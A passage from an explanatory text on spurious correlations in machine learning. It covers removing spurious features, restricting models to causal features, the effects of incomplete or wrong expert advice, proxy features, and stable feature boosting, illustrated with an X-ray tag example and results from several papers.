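Nobody knows $q$ in advance, so deciding whether to remove a factor requires a judgment about how the link will change. If the tag will either stay 90% reliable or become useless ($q$ = 0.5), removing it gives higher expected accuracy when the chance of the second outcome exceeds 25%. If the link might instead reverse, leaving the tag 10% reliable, the chance only has to exceed 12.5%. An expert who knows that every hospital chooses its own tags can make this judgment with confidence. The kind of error also matters, not just average accuracy, since the corrections for skin lesions led models to miss more cancers.

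### Removing a feature that adds no information

The tag carries information that the lung sign lacks, so removing it must reduce accuracy somewhat on similar data. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removal can raise a model's error even when the removed feature adds no information. In the paper's setting, the outcome $y$ and the spurious feature $s$ are both exact weighted sums of the core features $z$, so $s$ would not help someone who already knew $z$ and the right weights to predict $y$.

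But the model has fewer training examples than features, a situation called overparameterised, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in some settings. In one of their examples, the true relationships are

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3,$$

and the only training example has $z = (1, 0, 0)$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and the other features nothing. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. Its predictions then respond, through $s$, to two core features that never varied in training.

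| New case | True outcome | Prediction with $s$ | Prediction without $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = (0, 1, 0)$, so $s = 2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $z = (0, 0, 1)$, so $s = -2$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Removing $s$ makes the model worse on cases like the one in the upper row and better on cases like the one in the lower row. The training data can't show which kind will be more common when the model is used.

Even when the data are balanced so that $s$ and $y$ are unrelated, the weight on $s$ can differ from zero, because it also depends on how the core features vary across the training examples. Khani and Liang prove that, for any values of $s$ and $y$ that are not proportional to each other, removing $s$ raises the error with some core features and lowers it with others. Removing $s$ can also shift weight to another spurious feature. In a similar example with two spurious features, each has a weight of 2/3,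 and removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

The same pattern appeared in real data. A small neural network was trained on only 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrity faces to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings feature | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
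|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removal lowered average accuracy by one point but raised accuracy on the worst group by 26, so many teams would call it a success.

Hiding 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", from a toxic-comment classifier lowered its accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments that contained "gay", accuracy fell by 40 percentage points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on harmless ones. Part of the overall drop may be due to biased labels. For example, annotators had labelled the comment "username is gay" as toxic, and a model can't reproduce that bias when the word is hidden.

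Khani and Liang also tested the shift to other spurious features by adding hair colour to the lipstick model and then removing it. They counted a prediction as correct only if it was right both with and without the earrings feature switched on. By this measure accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%. The effect is in the predicted direction but small. In another experiment, with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew, so this mechanism should matter most when labelled data are scarce.

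Their remedy, robust self-training, needs unlabelled examples:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature.
2. Use its predictions to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on the original and the newly labelled examples.

On the faces, this recovered most of the lost point and kept nearly all of the gain for the worst group. In the linear theory, however, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, including the −2 in the earlier table, because it learns to reconstruct $s$ from the core features. Changing $s$ alone no longer affects its predictions, but it still makes the same mistaken inferences.

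### Keeping only the causes

A much stricter correction is to keep only features that cause the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was a table of named features, divided into domains such as places or population groups, so that they could train a model on some domains and test it on others. To decide which features were causes, they consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner.

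| Class | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, past smoking |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome also affects them | Obesity, diet |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects the feature | Hypertension, heart disease |

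In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, followed by models with only the causal features. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains, and in seven tasks the drop was significantly larger than with all features. Even adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them.

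To check whether misclassified features might affect their results, Nastl and Hardt trained 468,000 more models. They left out one causal feature at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. No subset clearly beat the full set in new domains, except in one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. The subsets that did better in that task all lacked the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the result, so the exception isn't evidence in favour of causal features.

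One reply is that the shifts were too mild. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave better predictions only after a strong shift. Similarly, in the X-ray example, following the tag remains the most accurate rule at any $q$ above 0.8. Nastl and Hardt accept that causal methods might succeed on other data, and suggest as a candidate the problem behind the asthma case, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital.

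The causal sets were also very incomplete. The set for predicting deaths in hospital contained only 5 of 7,491 features. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome, so the comparison partly measures how much useful information was missing. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, but in 15 tasks, models using them still lost about as much accuracy between domains as models using all the features.

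Finally, banning one known artefact is a much smaller step than keeping only causes. The random subsets come closer to banning one artefact, but an expert doesn't pick features at random. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) supports the distinction. It argues that removal is more tractable when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does in the coloured digits, than when it is complex and shifts subtly. A hospital's tag resembles the colour in these respects, but most columns in a social survey probably don't.

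In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) partly replicated the results on eight datasets, using Nastl and Hardt's classes. The table gives average accuracy in new domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |

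The strictly causal feature sets again did clearly worse, but whether the full set beat the arguably causal one depended on the method. Reddy and colleagues attribute the value of non-causal features to hidden confounders, such as a state's economic policy, which may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policy isn't in the data, other features can partly stand in for it. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the differences they measured between domains in the features, the outcomes and the links between them could also have other causes.

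Causal knowledge may work better as a guide to which features to prefer than as a rule for excluding them. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that constructs new features for tabular data and uses approximate causal structure only as a guide. It kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when the data shifted from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, features from a rival program guided by correlations performed worse than the unprocessed features.

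### When the advice is incomplete or wrong

Suppose the X-rays also differ in brightness, and brightness matches the diagnosis for 85% of patients. Within each class, brightness is independent of the tag and the lung sign. The log-odds are then 2.20 for the tag, 1.73 for brightness and 1.39 for the sign, so any two that agree outweigh the third. If an expert flags only the tag, the model retrained without it follows brightness whenever brightness and the sign conflict.

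| New hospital | Nothing removed | Tag removed | Tag and brightness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same links as in training | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| Tag no longer predicts disease | 82.5% | 85% | 80% |
| Brightness no longer predicts disease | 85% | 50% | 80% |
| Neither predicts disease | 65% | 50% | 80% |

Removing only the tag raises the model's score by 2.5 points where the tag is misleading but lowers it by 35 points where brightness is misleading, because the tag had been helping the lung sign outweigh brightness.

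Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives the general rule for a linear model of this kind. Correcting one factor lowers accuracy in exactly those groups where the model had been right only because of that factor. But accuracy on the worst group never falls as the expert flags more factors. In the example, the worst group is the patients for whom both the tag and the brightness are misleading, and its accuracy stays at zero until the expert flags both.

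Alavi found the same pattern in neural networks trained on photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark were spurious factors. Correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The losses were much larger on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted artefacts. Correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading. The artefacts were artificial, and the paper is a preprint whose proofs and experiments relied heavily on AI tools. But the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also warns that removing known shortcuts can make a model rely on unknown ones.

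Wrong advice can do more damage than missing advice. Alavi simulated wrong advice by replacing some of the birds with birds of the other class while keeping the labels, which trained the network to ignore the bird itself. When only the background was corrected, making 5% of the edits wrong in this way cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The network was more robust to these errors when the watermark was corrected too.

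In the X-ray example, suppose brightness matches the diagnosis for only 75% of patients, and a team corrects the tag with edited images. The lung sign outweighs brightness as long as fewer than about 8% of the edits change the sign without changing the label. If the team also corrects brightness, the sign no longer has to outweigh it, and the limit rises to 50%.

Testing on similar data may not reveal the mistake. If an expert flags the lung sign instead of the tag, the model follows the tag and still scores 90% at the original hospital, as it did before. Checking the edits is more informative. Alavi checked 50 edits of each kind and found that all 50 swapped birds were wrong. Without this check, the swapped birds entered the training data, and worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

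### Proxies for a removed factor

Removing a factor can also fail, even when experts were right to flag it, if other features reveal it. This is why hiding race from the model of reoffending barely changed its errors.

Suppose the technicians who use the tag also tend to leave a wide border around the image, and border and tag agree in a share $r$ of the images, whatever the diagnosis. The border then matches the diagnosis in a share

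$$0.9\,r + 0.1\,(1-r) = 0.1 + 0.8\,r$$

of the images. This exceeds the lung sign's 80% whenever $r$ is above 0.875. If $r$ is 0.95, a model without the tag follows the border and scores 86% at the original hospital. In a hospital where neither mark is related to disease it scores 50%, the same as if nobody had removed the tag. A surprisingly small loss of accuracy after a removal can therefore be a warning that the model has found a substitute.

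A penalty on statistical dependence between the predictions and the factor applies to the predictions rather than to particular inputs, so it can reduce the model's reliance on proxies that nobody has identified. However, it may also discourage the model from using useful features that the factor affects.

### Adjusting the factor's use to each hospital

A tag that is rare among the sick and common among the healthy is as informative as one with the opposite pattern, provided the model knows which pattern applies. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose a method that keeps such a feature and relearns its meaning in each new place, without any diagnoses from there. It is called stable feature boosting, and in the X-ray example it would work roughly as follows:

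1. Train one model on the lung sign alone.
2. Use that model to give each unlabelled image from the new hospital a provisional diagnosis.
3. Measure how often tagged and untagged patients receive a provisional diagnosis of disease.
4. Correct these rates for the lung model's known errors.
5. Add the log-odds from the tag to those from the lung sign, and subtract the log-odds of disease in that hospital so that they don't count twice.

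The correction in step 4 is

$$P(\text{sick} \mid \text{tag}) = \frac{P(\text{provisionally sick} \mid \text{tag}) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the shares of healthy and sick patients whose provisional diagnosis is right. Suppose half of the patients are sick, and the tag appears on 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. If the lung model simply calls everyone with the sign sick, both shares are 0.8, and 26% of tagged patients get a provisional diagnosis of disease. The formula gives (0.26 − 0.2)/0.6, which is 10%, the true figure. The adjusted model is then right for 90% of patients, compared with 80% for the lung sign alone and 10% for the old tag rule. (The actual method uses the lung model's probabilities, from which it can also estimate $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ without true diagnoses.)

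Eastwood and colleagues tested this on very similar synthetic data, where the stable feature predicted the label correctly 75% of the time and the other feature's link to the label reversed in the test data. Ordinary training scored 9.9%, invariant risk minimisation 74.9% and their method 89.2%. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adjusting to the new style improved their method's accuracy on all four, for example from 69.7% to 71.8% on sketches.

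The method needs a reliable stable feature and assumes that the two features are independent among cases with the same label. It also assumes that the stable feature indicates the same chance of disease everywhere, which is false when hospitals differ in how common the disease is. It does not help an expert who considers the factor unacceptable no matter how well it predicts. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods they compared performed about equally well once properly tuned.
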